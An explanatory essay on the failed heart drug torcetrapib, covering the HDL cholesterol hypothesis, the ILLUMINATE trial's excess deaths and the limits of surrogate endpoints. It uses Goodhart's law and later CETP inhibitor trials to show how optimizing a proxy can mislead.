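# Torcetrapib and Goodhart's law: what a failed heart drug shows about optimizing a proxy

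## Why raising HDL cholesterol looked like a safe goal before 2004

Pfizer developed the drug torcetrapib to prevent heart attacks by raising HDL cholesterol, often called "good" cholesterol. In ILLUMINATE, a trial of 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk, it raised HDL cholesterol by 72% and lowered LDL cholesterol, the "bad" kind, by 25% (Armitage, Holmes and Preiss, 2019, *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events*). Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006 because more patients were dying on torcetrapib than on the comparison treatment (93 against 59 in the published count).

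### What HDL, LDL and CETP do

Cholesterol does not dissolve in blood, so it travels inside lipoproteins, small particles of fat and protein. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles and the larger very-low-density lipoprotein (VLDL) particles each carry one molecule of apolipoprotein B (apoB), so the level of apoB in the blood is in effect a count of these particles. The count matters because apoB particles help lipid build up in the artery wall, where it leads to inflammation (Chang, Laffin and colleagues, 2024, *Obicetrapib*). This process, called atherosclerosis, causes most heart attacks.

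Physiologists believed that high-density lipoprotein (HDL) played the opposite role. HDL particles pick up cholesterol from tissues, including artery walls, and the cholesterol then travels to the liver, a process called reverse cholesterol transport. *Increased Coronary Heart Disease in Japanese-American Men* (Zhong, Sharp and colleagues, 1996) listed other ways HDL might protect arteries, including antioxidant effects. But the "HDL cholesterol" on a laboratory report measures only how much cholesterol the HDL particles contained when the blood was drawn, not how fast cholesterol was moving through them.

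Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) circulates mostly attached to HDL. It moves cholesteryl ester, the form in which lipoproteins store cholesterol, from HDL to VLDL and LDL in exchange for triglyceride, another fat, molecule for molecule. A drug that blocks CETP leaves the cholesteryl ester in HDL, which raises HDL cholesterol and lowers LDL cholesterol. In an early study of healthy volunteers, according to Armitage and colleagues, torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by as much as 90% and cut LDL cholesterol by up to 42% and apoB by 26%.

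HDL can hold more cholesterol because it is collecting more from the arteries or because it is unloading less, and CETP is one of the routes by which it unloads. CETP also helps produce the small, nearly empty HDL particles that take up most of the cholesterol leaving cells. Christopher Fielding and Richard Havel therefore argued in a 1996 commentary that blocking CETP might raise HDL cholesterol while reducing the amount of cholesterol removed from arteries. Miller, Sirtori and Watts, who came to oppose the whole class of drugs, trace the concern to that commentary in *CETP inhibitors and cardiovascular disease* (2014).

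### The case for HDL

Most of the case for raising HDL cholesterol came from cohort studies, in which researchers measure the blood lipids of healthy people and count who falls ill over the following years. The best-known estimate dates from 2009, after torcetrapib. In *Major lipids, apolipoproteins, and risk of vascular disease*, the Emerging Risk Factors Collaboration pooled the records of 302,430 people from 68 such studies. After adjustment for several conventional risk factors, each extra 15 mg/dl of HDL cholesterol was associated with a hazard ratio of 0.78 for coronary heart disease, or an event rate about 22% lower. The unadjusted contrast looks larger, with 6.4 cases per 1,000 person-years in the third of people with the lowest HDL and 2.4 in the third with the highest. The direction of the relationship was already familiar in 2004. In 1996, Zhong and colleagues had described a strong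 inverse relationship with "poorly understood" mechanisms.

If the relationship were wholly causal, a person who started at 50 mg/dl and gained 72% would gain 36 mg/dl, or 2.4 steps of 15. Since 0.78 to the power 2.4 is about 0.55, coronary risk would fall by about 45%, as a crude extrapolation. But the cohort studies could not show that raising HDL would reduce risk at all. People with low HDL are also more likely to smoke, to be overweight and to have high triglycerides and blood sugar, and researchers can adjust only for factors they have measured well. More basically, the studies compared people who happened to have different HDL levels and included nobody whose HDL a drug had raised.

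The Japanese families offered a closer parallel to torcetrapib because some members lacked CETP, the protein the drug blocks. *Increased high-density lipoprotein levels* (Inazu et al., 1990) reported the same faulty CETP gene in four families from three regions of Japan. Ten people with two faulty copies had an average HDL cholesterol of 4.24 mmol/l (about 164 mg/dl), more than three times the usual level. They also had low LDL cholesterol and low apoB. The team saw no sign of premature atherosclerosis in these families and suggested that the condition "may be associated with an increased life span".

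Ten people are far too few to establish a rate of heart attacks, and the team had searched families that already had high HDL. The ten also had low LDL, so even if they were protected, their HDL may have played no part.

A larger study of CETP mutations, published eight years before ILLUMINATE began, suggested the opposite. Zhong and colleagues examined 3,469 elderly men of Japanese ancestry in Hawaii and expected to find less heart disease among those with a CETP mutation. Instead, 21% of the carriers had definite coronary disease, against 16% of the other men, even though the carriers had higher HDL. After adjustment for HDL and other risk factors, the carriers' odds of disease were 1.68 times as high. This evidence was not decisive either. Only 193 men carried a mutation, the unadjusted result barely reached statistical significance, and the survey included only men who had survived to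 old age, with an average age of about 78. Carriers with HDL above 60 mg/dl also had as little disease as anyone else.

An advantage of animal experiments was that researchers controlled the cause themselves. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* notes that mice, rats, dogs and pigs have no CETP, so rabbits were the convenient choice. The results were encouraging. *Advances in immunotherapy modalities for atherosclerosis* describes an experiment in which a vaccine against CETP raised HDL in rabbits on a high-fat diet by 42%, lowered LDL by 24% and shrank arterial lesions by about 40%. This shows that blocking CETP can protect rabbits, but not that the rise in HDL protected them, since LDL also fell. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition Reduces Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* reports that in rabbits with severely high cholesterol, dalcetrapib, another CETP inhibitor,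 raised HDL significantly but did not reduce atherosclerosis. The extent of disease in those rabbits was correlated with their non-HDL cholesterol. Armitage and colleagues add that journals may have published successful experiments more readily, and that results in rabbits may not apply to people. Experiments on mice given a CETP gene had contradictory results.

*Cholesteryl ester transfer protein* (Barter, Brewer and Chapman, 2003) presented the case for blocking CETP: CETP deficiency produces high HDL and low LDL, a profile that normally goes with healthy arteries, and the rabbit studies support blocking the protein. These points were all true, but they would also have been true if apoB particles caused the disease and HDL had no effect on it. According to Miller and colleagues, when ILLUMINATE began in July 2004, nobody had settled how blocking CETP affects HDL function, or whether it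 raises or lowers the risk of heart disease in humans.

### Surrogate endpoints and Prentice's criterion

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as a blood level, that researchers use in a trial in place of a clinical outcome such as death, heart attack or stroke. Heart attacks are infrequent, so a trial that counts them needs thousands of patients and several years, whereas an effective drug quickly changes blood lipids in almost everyone who takes it. An early study of dalcetrapib showed a 34% rise in HDL cholesterol with only 198 healthy volunteers, while ILLUMINATE, which counted clinical outcomes, enrolled about 15,000 people.

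The biostatistician Ross Prentice asked what a measurement would have to be like to deserve this use. A good correlation with the outcome was not enough for Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. He required that a test for a treatment effect on the surrogate also be a valid test for a treatment effect on the true outcome. The working version of the criterion is that, given the surrogate, the outcome no longer depends on the treatment:

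$$\lambda_T(t;\, S(t),\, x) = \lambda_T(t;\, S(t))$$

Here $T$ is the time at which a patient has the outcome, $x$ is the treatment, $S(t)$ is the patient's record on the surrogate up to time $t$, and $\lambda_T$ is the rate at which the outcome occurs at time $t$ among patients who have not yet had it. Prentice also requires the surrogate to carry some information about the outcome, so that $\lambda_T(t;\, S(t)) \neq \lambda_T(t)$.

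The event rate in a treatment group is the average risk across its patients' surrogate records. If patients with the same record run the same risk whichever treatment they take, two groups can have different event rates only if they contain different mixtures of records. A treatment that raises or lowers the event rate must therefore also change the surrogate.

For HDL, this means that two patients with the same HDL history must face the same risk of death, even if one has that history because of torcetrapib and the other because of inheritance. The cohort studies provide evidence only about Prentice's added condition, that HDL predicts disease. They do not test the main equation because they do not compare people taking the drug with people not taking it.

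Prentice also argued that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. A series of blood pressure readings might be adequate for comparing blood pressure drugs, he wrote, but useless for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Cholesterol could serve as a surrogate for mortality as long as the treatments did not change mortality "via pathways that bypass the proposed surrogate". But researchers can test this only with data on both the surrogate and the outcome, and for a new kind of drug that means running the long trial they had hoped to avoid.

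### Earlier warnings

Cardiology had already had one disaster from treating a proxy. People who have frequent extra heartbeats (ventricular premature beats) after a heart attack have a higher risk of sudden death. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, so doctors inferred that the drugs would save lives and wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions, as the cardiologist Mike Lauer recalls in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018). Many doctors thought a placebo trial would be unethical.

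The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) went ahead anyway, recruiting heart attack survivors with at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Each patient first tried one or more of three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Those whose premature beats were suppressed were then randomly assigned to the active drug or a placebo. By March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had entered this main comparison. According to the CAST *Preliminary report* (1989), after an average of ten months 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 on the matching placebo (3.0%), a relative risk of 2.5. The excess deaths cannot be explained by the drugs failing to move the surrogate, because the investigators had confirmed suppression in every patient before the comparison began.

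In 1996 the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets listed ways a surrogate can mislead. Fleming later illustrated the list with examples in a talk published in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). The surrogate may not be on the causal path. Pregnant women with HIV who have few CD4 immune cells infect their babies more often, but raising the cell count with interleukin-2 does not reduce transmission. The disease may also cause harm through several paths while the treatment acts only on the one that runs through the surrogate, in which case the surrogate overstates the benefit. A surrogate can also understate the benefit. Gamma-interferon cut serious infections by 70% in children with an inherited immune disorder but had no effect on the laboratory measure of bacterial killing that researchers had meant to rely on. Finally,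 the treatment may have off-target effects, which are unrelated to the disease process. Fleming put encainide and flecainide in this last category.

One of his other cases closely resembles what later happened with torcetrapib. In patients with end-stage kidney disease, every ten-point rise in hematocrit, the share of the blood that consists of red cells, was associated with a 30% lower risk of death. A trial published in 1998 used high doses of the drug Epogen to raise hematocrit by nearly ten points more than standard doses did. Deaths rose by 30%, although the correlation alone implied that they would fall by at least a quarter.

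Lipids had a better record as surrogates than heartbeats or red cells. Early cholesterol treatments had lowered LDL by about 10% with no effect on overall survival, but statins lowered it by about 30%, and with them the fall in LDL began to predict longer life. This evidence covered only statins and LDL. Fleming uses the word "bridging" for applying a surrogate validated with one drug to another that works differently, and he gives torcetrapib as his example of how this can fail. In 2004, HDL could have failed as a surrogate for at least two of the reasons in the 1996 list, because it might not have been on the causal path and torcetrapib might have had other effects in the body.

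An older and more general form of the warning came from economics. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, stated it in Sydney in 1975, as Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* recounts. He and Andrew Crockett had asked in 1970 whether the quantity of money ran ahead of output and prices, and the relationship looked quite stable at first, according to *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018). It broke down when governments tried to use it to guide policy. As Goodhart (2006) words it, such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People change their behavior to meet the target, and *Goodhart's law* (2018) adds that the authorities who set a target have their own reasons to show that they have hit it, and may overlook manipulation.

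The version most people now quote is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She wrote it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), about the spread of audit in British universities, where the state had begun to grade teaching, research and administration. Such a grade is informative only while the people it describes are not working to improve the grade itself. Goodhart and Strathern were both describing people who change their behavior in response to a measure, but a drug can raise HDL and leave the arteries unchanged without anyone changing their behavior.

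## The ILLUMINATE trial and its early stop, 2004 to 2007

Pfizer began developing torcetrapib around 1990, and by 2004 it was fairly clear that the drug raised HDL cholesterol. *Surrogate End Points and FDA Approval* (Psaty and Lumley) cites an early report on 19 patients in whom 120 mg a day raised HDL by 46%, or by 61% in those who also took atorvastatin, Pfizer's own statin. The 90% rise in healthy volunteers had come at twice that dose. Two eight-week trials then tested a range of doses in people with below-average HDL. Among 162 people who took torcetrapib or a placebo, HDL rose by 9% at the lowest dose (10 mg a day) and 55% at the highest (90 mg). Among 174 people already on atorvastatin, the increase ranged from 8% to 40%, and LDL fell further than on the statin alone, according to *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein (CETP) Inhibitors* (Neeli and Rader, 2008). Pfizer chose 60 mg a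 day for its large trials.

Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, as researchers knew from the phase 2 trials, the mid-sized studies before the large final ones (Medical Xpress, *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs*, 2007). Steven Nissen, a Cleveland Clinic cardiologist who led one of the later torcetrapib trials, described the rise as slight, about 3 mm Hg on average. Even after the drug had failed, he told Patient Care's *Mortality in Phase III Trial Pulls Plug on HDL-Booster* that he thought the rise was too small to account for the number of deaths. But high blood pressure is a well-established cause of heart attacks and strokes. So before anyone had counted clinical outcomes, torcetrapib had improved two surrogates and worsened a third, and its developers were betting that the lipids would matter more.

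### Pfizer's stake in the drug

Pfizer's atorvastatin, sold as Lipitor, was the best-selling medicine in the world, with $13 billion in annual sales, but the company expected to lose patent protection for it in 2010 and had few other new drugs close to market. By the end of 2006, Pfizer had spent nearly $1 billion on torcetrapib, according to *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer* (Berenson, 2006), or $800 million, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Pfizer Ends Clinical Trials for the CETP,Torcetrapib (Illuminate) Due to Safety Concerns* (2006). Nissen told Berenson that torcetrapib, if it worked, "would probably have been the largest-selling pharmaceutical in history".

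Pfizer planned to test and sell torcetrapib only in a fixed combination with Lipitor (atorvastatin). If the combination pill succeeded, Pfizer could have kept selling it as a new brand-name product after other companies began making cheap atorvastatin. Jerry Avorn, a physician, criticized the plan in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in June 2005. Health Care Renewal's *"Crying All the Way to the Bank" Revisited* (2005) summarizes his complaint that the trials would produce no information about torcetrapib alone or with another company's statin, and that doctors would be unable to prescribe it in either of those ways. Avorn wrote that the design might not serve prescribers, patients, payers or regulators, but that it "superbly" met the sponsor's business needs. He wanted the National Institutes of Health to pay for trials in the public interest. By February 2006, Pfizer was considering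 selling torcetrapib on its own as well (KevinMD, *Pfizer is considering marketing torcetrapib on its own*, 2006).

Avorn was right about what the trials would leave out. Pairing torcetrapib with atorvastatin (Lipitor) was less of a problem for judging safety, because both groups in ILLUMINATE took atorvastatin and only one took torcetrapib. Any difference between the groups too large to be chance had to come from torcetrapib, either by itself or through an interaction with atorvastatin. The trial could not separate those two possibilities. *Drug designed to raise HDL levels falls down* (Honey, 2007) lists an unwanted interaction with atorvastatin among the possible reasons for the failure.

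### How ILLUMINATE worked

ILLUMINATE took patients aged 45 to 75 who had cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes. Nearly half had already had a heart attack. Over four to ten weeks, doctors adjusted each patient's atorvastatin to bring LDL cholesterol below 100 mg/dl, and they excluded anyone who missed that target or had uncontrolled high blood pressure. The investigators then randomly assigned 7,533 patients to atorvastatin plus 60 mg of torcetrapib and 7,534 to atorvastatin plus a placebo (American College of Cardiology, *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events*). Neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting torcetrapib. Random assignment ran from 23 August 2004 to 28 December 2005 (Williams, Murthy and colleagues, 2018, *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics*).

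The primary outcome was the time to a patient's first major cardiovascular event, defined as death from coronary heart disease, a nonfatal heart attack, a stroke, or hospitalization for unstable angina, a dangerous form of chest pain. A composite outcome like this gives a trial more events to count, so it can detect a smaller effect. Death from any cause was a secondary outcome. The investigators planned to follow patients for an average of 4.5 years, but the median follow-up was 550 days, about a third of that.

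### The board's recommendation

Pfizer had hired a board of independent scientists to monitor the trial. Each month the board compared the two groups, and nobody at Pfizer could see the figures. About a month before the trial ended, the board formally told Pfizer that there was no reason to stop it, according to Medical Xpress. On 30 November 2006, Pfizer's chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, told investors that torcetrapib would be "one of the most important compounds of our generation", according to Honey.

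The next evening the board recommended stopping the trial. It had just reviewed a quarterly analysis as well as the usual monthly safety report, and had counted 82 deaths on torcetrapib against 51 in the comparison group. Heart failure and other problems were also more common on the drug. Berenson reports that the board members saw no possibility that the results would shift in torcetrapib's favor.

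Pfizer's chief scientist, John LaMattina, heard the news at 7 a.m. on Saturday 2 December. Senior executives were on a conference call by eight, and within three hours they had decided to end the trial. During the day Pfizer notified the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and told more than 100 investigators to take patients off the drug. Shortly after nine that night, it announced that it was ending all development of torcetrapib.

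The board had some reason not to stop the trial sooner. If torcetrapib had made no difference to survival, each of the 133 deaths would have been about equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least as lopsided as 82 to 51 would occur about 1% of the time. That is strong evidence from a single look at the data, but the board looked every month, and each further look made it more likely that a worrying gap would appear by chance. Gorm Boje Jensen and John Hampton made a similar point in the *British Medical Journal*, as reported in PharmaTimes' *Responsibilities weigh heavily on DSMBs* (2007). They called it "simplistic" to say that the trial had caused 31 unnecessary deaths, and thought the board was right to wait until it could be reasonably confident of harm, since stopping too early might deny many later patients a useful drug.

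They went too far in adding that nobody had any hypothesis under which blocking CETP would do serious harm. Fielding and Havel's commentary and the study of Japanese-American men had both given grounds for concern in 1996. Still, few specialists expected deaths. Daniel Rader, senior author of the first published paper on torcetrapib, told Honey that there had been legitimate doubts about how much the drug would help, but that he had not anticipated an increase in deaths.

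### The results

Barter, Caulfield and colleagues published the full results eleven months after the trial stopped, in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (2007). The table combines their figures with details from the American College of Cardiology. The lipid and blood pressure rows show the change from the start of treatment to 12 months.

| | Torcetrapib plus atorvastatin | Atorvastatin plus placebo |
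|---|---|---|
| HDL cholesterol | +34.2 mg/dl (+72.1%) | +0.5 mg/dl |
| LDL cholesterol | −21.5 mg/dl (−24.9%) | +0.9 mg/dl |
| Systolic blood pressure | +5.4 mm Hg | +0.9 mm Hg |
| Patients with a major cardiovascular event | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| Deaths from any cause | 93 | 59 |
| Deaths from cardiovascular causes | 49 | 35 |
| Deaths from other causes | 40 | 20 |

Torcetrapib also lowered potassium in the blood and raised sodium, bicarbonate and aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain sodium. Systolic pressure rose 4.5 mm Hg more than in the comparison group, a larger rise than the earlier trials had suggested.

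The hazard ratio for major cardiovascular events was 1.25 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44). The crude extrapolation from the cohort studies had implied a fall in risk of about 45%, and the drop in LDL should have lowered it further.

The hazard ratio for death from any cause was 1.58 (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19), so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 119%. The excess included deaths from causes other than heart disease. Rader (2007) points out in *Illuminating HDL* that cancer killed 24 patients on torcetrapib and 14 in the comparison group, while infections killed nine patients on torcetrapib and none in the comparison group. These counts are small, so they are much weaker evidence than the total number of deaths. Barter and colleagues described the mechanism of the harm as unknown.

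The 58% increase in deaths was a rise from about 7.8 per 1,000 patients in the comparison group to 12.3 per 1,000 on torcetrapib. That is 4.5 extra deaths per 1,000 patients over roughly 18 months, or one for every 220 people who took the drug. Psaty and Lumley give the yearly figure, about 3 per 1,000. They also put the extra cardiovascular events at 12 per 1,000 person-years, but that looks like a mistake, because 12 per 1,000 is the difference over the whole trial. The yearly figure is nearer 8.

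Many accounts still give the deaths as 82 on torcetrapib and 51 in the comparison group. That was the board's interim count, the only one available in December 2006, and Medical Xpress repeated it on the day the full results came out. The final analysis includes 11 more deaths on torcetrapib and 8 more in the comparison group, which hardly changes the ratio between them. The interim count was lower presumably because news of some deaths had not reached the trial's central records when the board met.

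### The imaging trials

While ILLUMINATE was running, Pfizer ran three smaller trials that used a second kind of surrogate, the state of the artery wall. Plaque is a step closer to a heart attack than blood lipids are, and it changes enough in two years to be measured in a trial of about a thousand patients.

ILLUSTRATE enrolled 1,188 people with coronary disease. Cardiologists passed a small ultrasound probe into a coronary artery at the start and after 24 months, and 910 patients completed both scans. Torcetrapib raised HDL by about 61% and lowered LDL by 20% relative to atorvastatin alone, according to *Effect of torcetrapib on the progression of coronary atherosclerosis* (2007). The average patient on the drug ended up with more HDL than LDL cholesterol, which Nissen said no major trial had achieved before. The main measure, the percentage of the artery's volume that plaque occupied,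 rose by 0.12% with torcetrapib and 0.19% with atorvastatin alone, a difference easily explained by chance (P = 0.72). One secondary measure, total plaque volume, slightly favored torcetrapib. The drug also raised systolic blood pressure by 4.6 mm Hg.

The two RADIANCE trials used ultrasound from outside the body to measure the wall thickness of the carotid artery in the neck. RADIANCE 1 studied 850 patients with familial hypercholesterolemia, an inherited condition that causes very high LDL. Torcetrapib raised HDL by 52% and lowered LDL by 21%, but overall wall thickness did not differ between the groups, and in one segment the disease seemed to advance faster on torcetrapib. RADIANCE 2 studied 752 patients with various lipid disorders and also showed no benefit. Armitage and colleagues report that blood pressure rose in both trials.

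The second surrogate was therefore a better guide than HDL, since it correctly showed that the lipid changes were not slowing the disease. But it gave little sign that the drug was killing people. Only 14 patients died in ILLUSTRATE, 1.4% of the torcetrapib group and 1.0% of the comparison group, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management Using Coronary Ultrasound* (2010). Even at ILLUMINATE's death rates, two years of treatment in ILLUSTRATE would have produced only about ten deaths in the torcetrapib group and six in the comparison group, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

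Confusion between the trials has led to at least one published error. In *Lessons from Torcetrapib*, Ewart (2008) wrote that the increase in cardiovascular events and deaths "was not statistically significant", citing the ILLUSTRATE paper. In ILLUMINATE, the trial that led Pfizer to abandon the drug, both increases were significant (P = 0.001 for events and P = 0.006 for deaths). Ewart also wrote that Pfizer had withdrawn a licensing application, but in December 2006 the company was still preparing to submit one.

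### Why torcetrapib never went on sale

Pfizer began measuring clinical outcomes before it sought approval for torcetrapib, so no doctor ever prescribed the drug outside a trial. Psaty and Lumley contrast this with ezetimibe, another lipid drug. The FDA approved ezetimibe in October 2002 because it lowered LDL, but the large trial to test whether it prevented heart attacks and strokes did not start until January 2006. Sales of ezetimibe and its combination pill reached $5 billion in 2007.

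If Pfizer had taken that route with torcetrapib, the harm might have stayed hidden for years. The first patients would have had heart disease, so their doctors would not have been surprised when some had heart attacks. Psaty and Lumley argue that voluntary reports of side effects could not have revealed an extra 3 deaths per 1,000 patients a year, and that even a very good observational study would have had difficulty detecting them. Among a million patients, that rate would have meant 3,000 extra deaths a year.

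However, torcetrapib came closer to reaching the market than this account suggests. Pfizer hoped for approval in 2007, but ILLUMINATE was not due to finish until 2009, so the application would presumably have relied on lipids and the imaging trials. Under its guidance at the time, the FDA generally expected a lipid drug to lower LDL by at least 15%, and torcetrapib exceeded that. The agency might still have refused approval because of the flat imaging results and the rise in blood pressure. But if the evidence of excess deaths had taken another year or two to become convincing, torcetrapib could have been on the market by then.

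## What later drugs and genetic studies showed about the cause, 2007 to 2026

ILLUMINATE showed that torcetrapib harmed patients, but one trial of one drug could not show why it harmed them or why a 72% rise in HDL cholesterol had not protected them. These are separate questions, because a toxic side effect could have killed patients whether or not HDL protects arteries. Between 2008 and 2017, researchers tested three more CETP inhibitors in large outcome trials, and geneticists found ways to test HDL without using a drug.

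### Why torcetrapib did harm

The usual explanation is an off-target effect. Torcetrapib raises aldosterone, which makes the kidneys retain sodium, and this raises blood pressure. The changes in sodium, potassium and bicarbonate in ILLUMINATE fit this account. Blocking CETP does not seem to be responsible, since torcetrapib also raised blood pressure in rats, which have no CETP (Sviridov, 2014, in *High-Density Lipoprotein*).

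The later drugs support the same conclusion. Evacetrapib and anacetrapib both raised HDL by more than 100%, so they blocked CETP at least as thoroughly as torcetrapib did. But in their outcome trials, systolic pressure rose by only 1.2 mm Hg on evacetrapib and 0.7 mm Hg on anacetrapib, according to Armitage and colleagues, compared with 5.4 mm Hg on torcetrapib.

It is harder to show that the aldosterone effect killed anyone. Among patients who took torcetrapib, Barter and colleagues found a higher risk of death in those whose potassium fell, or whose bicarbonate rose, by more than the median. One would expect this if aldosterone did the damage, but the investigators chose these comparisons after seeing the results, and potassium also falls for other reasons, such as illness or diuretics. Patients with larger rises in blood pressure did not die more often, which counts against blood pressure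 as the main route. Nor would blood pressure explain the excess of deaths from infection, if that excess was real. Barter and colleagues therefore left the mechanism open.

Armitage and colleagues are more confident, and think the rise in blood pressure probably outweighed any benefit from the lipid changes. This may well be true, but canceling a benefit only brings the hazard ratio back to 1, and in ILLUMINATE it was 1.25.

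### How large the hidden harm would have to be

If HDL really is protective, the off-target effect must have been bad enough to cancel that protection and then add the harm that the trial recorded. HDL cholesterol rose by 34 mg/dl, from about 49 to 83. If the cohort association (0.78 for each 15 mg/dl) were wholly causal, that rise should have multiplied risk by

$$0.78^{34/15} \approx 0.57$$

The observed figure was 1.25, so everything else the drug did would have had to multiply risk by 1.25/0.57, or about 2.2.

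Armitage and colleagues suggest a weaker assumption, by analogy with statins: only half of the association would appear in a trial, or an 11% lower risk for each 15 mg/dl rise in HDL cholesterol. The table also includes the possibility that HDL has no effect on risk. The ranges in the last column come from the trial's confidence interval, 1.09 to 1.44.

| Share of the HDL association that is causal | Expected effect of HDL on risk | Harm needed from other effects |
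|---|---|---|
| All | × 0.57 | × 2.2 (1.9 to 2.5) |
| Half | × 0.77 | × 1.6 (1.4 to 1.9) |
| None | × 1.00 | × 1.25 (1.09 to 1.44) |

The figure used in these calculations is for coronary disease in the general population, but the patients were at high risk, many already had heart disease, and the outcome included strokes. The calculations also rest on the assumptions that the relationship continues up to 83 mg/dl, that the benefit appears within 18 months, and that the drug's good and bad effects combine by multiplication. Including the fall in LDL would make the required harm somewhat larger.

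The calculation shows that anyone who still believed after 2006 that raising HDL was protective also had to believe that torcetrapib had a very toxic side effect, rather than the moderate one that would explain the result if raising HDL did nothing. This does not prove that raising HDL is useless. An off-target effect that more than doubles risk is possible, since encainide and flecainide multiplied deaths by 2.5 in CAST.

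Sviridov's similar calculation gives a required increase of 125%, close to the 2.2 above. The agreement is partly luck, because he treats the 25% rise in major cardiovascular events as a rise in mortality, assumes that HDL should have cut risk by 75%, and adds percentages that should be multiplied. He concludes that off-target effects are unlikely to explain why CETP inhibitors failed to help. That is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out that those effects caused the harm.

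### Three more CETP inhibitors

The best way to find out whether torcetrapib's side effects had hidden a benefit was to test CETP inhibitors without those side effects. Armitage and colleagues give the results of all four outcome trials. Each hazard ratio is for the trial's own primary outcome, a composite of major cardiovascular events.

| Trial and drug | Patients | Change in HDL cholesterol | Change in apoB | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
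|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILLUMINATE, torcetrapib | 15,067 | +70% | −15% | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.44) |
| dal-OUTCOMES, dalcetrapib | 15,871 | +27% | 0% | 1.04 (0.93 to 1.16) |
| ACCELERATE, evacetrapib | 12,092 | +132% | −19% | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| REVEAL, anacetrapib | 30,449 | +104% | −18% | 0.91 (0.85 to 0.97) |

Dalcetrapib, the weakest of the four drugs, is the most informative about HDL because it raised HDL cholesterol by about 11 mg/dl without changing apoB. That rise should have cut events by 17% if the cohort association were wholly causal, and by 8% if half of it were. The confidence interval excludes any reduction greater than 7%, so it clearly rules out a 17% reduction and only just rules out an 8% reduction.

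Armitage and colleagues still call dal-OUTCOMES inconclusive. All its patients had recently had an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or unstable angina), and changing lipid levels may not prevent early relapses in such patients. Lipid drugs also take time to work. Statins show only about half of their effect in the first year, and the investigators stopped dal-OUTCOMES after a median of 31 months because it had too little chance of success.

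The ACCELERATE results are harder to explain if raising HDL cholesterol lowers risk. Evacetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by about 60 mg/dl. A difference that large corresponds to a roughly 60% lower risk in the cohort studies, or a 37% lower risk if half the association were causal. The largest reduction within the trial's confidence interval was 9%. The delay in benefit cannot plausibly account for so large a gap over 26 months, and evacetrapib had no side effect like torcetrapib's that could have masked a benefit.

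But apoB fell by 19% in ACCELERATE, which should have reduced events slightly. Armitage and colleagues estimate a reduction of about 9% in so short a trial. That figure is at the very edge of the confidence interval, though they describe it as "comfortably" inside, so the result is compatible with a small benefit from lower apoB but is not evidence for one.

REVEAL was the only one of the four to succeed. It was twice as large as ILLUMINATE and followed patients for a median of 4.1 years. Anacetrapib made little difference in the first two years. Over the whole trial, however, 10.8% of patients on the drug had a heart attack, died of coronary disease or needed a procedure to reopen an artery, compared with 11.8% on placebo.

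A 9% reduction is about what the fall in apoB would produce without any help from HDL. In statin trials, lowering LDL cholesterol by 40 mg/dl cuts such events by around a quarter after the first year. Anacetrapib lowered non-HDL cholesterol, the cholesterol in all the apoB particles together, by 17 mg/dl, or 18%, which matches the fall in apoB itself. Applying the statin relationship gives

$$0.75^{17/40} \approx 0.88$$

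or 12% fewer events. The same sum with LDL cholesterol alone, which fell by 11 mg/dl when measured accurately, gives 8%. The observed 9% lies between them. The 42 mg/dl rise in HDL cholesterol, by contrast, would have halved the event rate if the cohort association were causal, and cut it by 28% if half of it were. REVEAL cannot exclude a very small contribution from HDL, but nothing is left over for HDL to explain.

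Anacetrapib never reached the market either. It builds up in fat tissue, and some people still had it in their blood four years after their last dose. Merck, its maker, decided not to seek approval.

### How the drugs misled the LDL test

The 11 mg/dl fall in LDL reported for REVEAL, or 17%, was measured in a subgroup using a more accurate method than the trial's standard blood test. The standard test showed a fall of 26 mg/dl, or 41%. Anyone who relied on it would have expected roughly twice the benefit.

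Laboratories rarely isolate LDL. Many estimate it with the Friedewald formula, which in mg/dl is

$$\text{LDL} = \text{total cholesterol} - \text{HDL} - \frac{\text{triglycerides}}{5}$$

The last term estimates the cholesterol in VLDL by assuming that VLDL carries one part cholesterol to five parts triglyceride. A CETP inhibitor stops the exchange of those two fats, so the apoB particles carry more triglyceride relative to their cholesterol. The formula then subtracts too much and underestimates LDL cholesterol. REVEAL used a direct chemical assay instead of the formula, but the assay had a similar error. The accurate method, beta quantification, physically removes the VLDL before measuring what remains.

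Armitage and colleagues report that the error mainly affects people whose LDL is already fairly low, around 60 to 80 mg/dl. In a trial of anacetrapib in people with familial hypercholesterolemia, who have high LDL, all three methods gave similar results. ILLUMINATE's patients started with an LDL of 80 mg/dl on atorvastatin, and the investigators used the formula. Torcetrapib's reported 25% cut in LDL may therefore have been closer to 15%, the amount by which apoB fell. That was also about the minimum cut the FDA then expected from a lipid drug.

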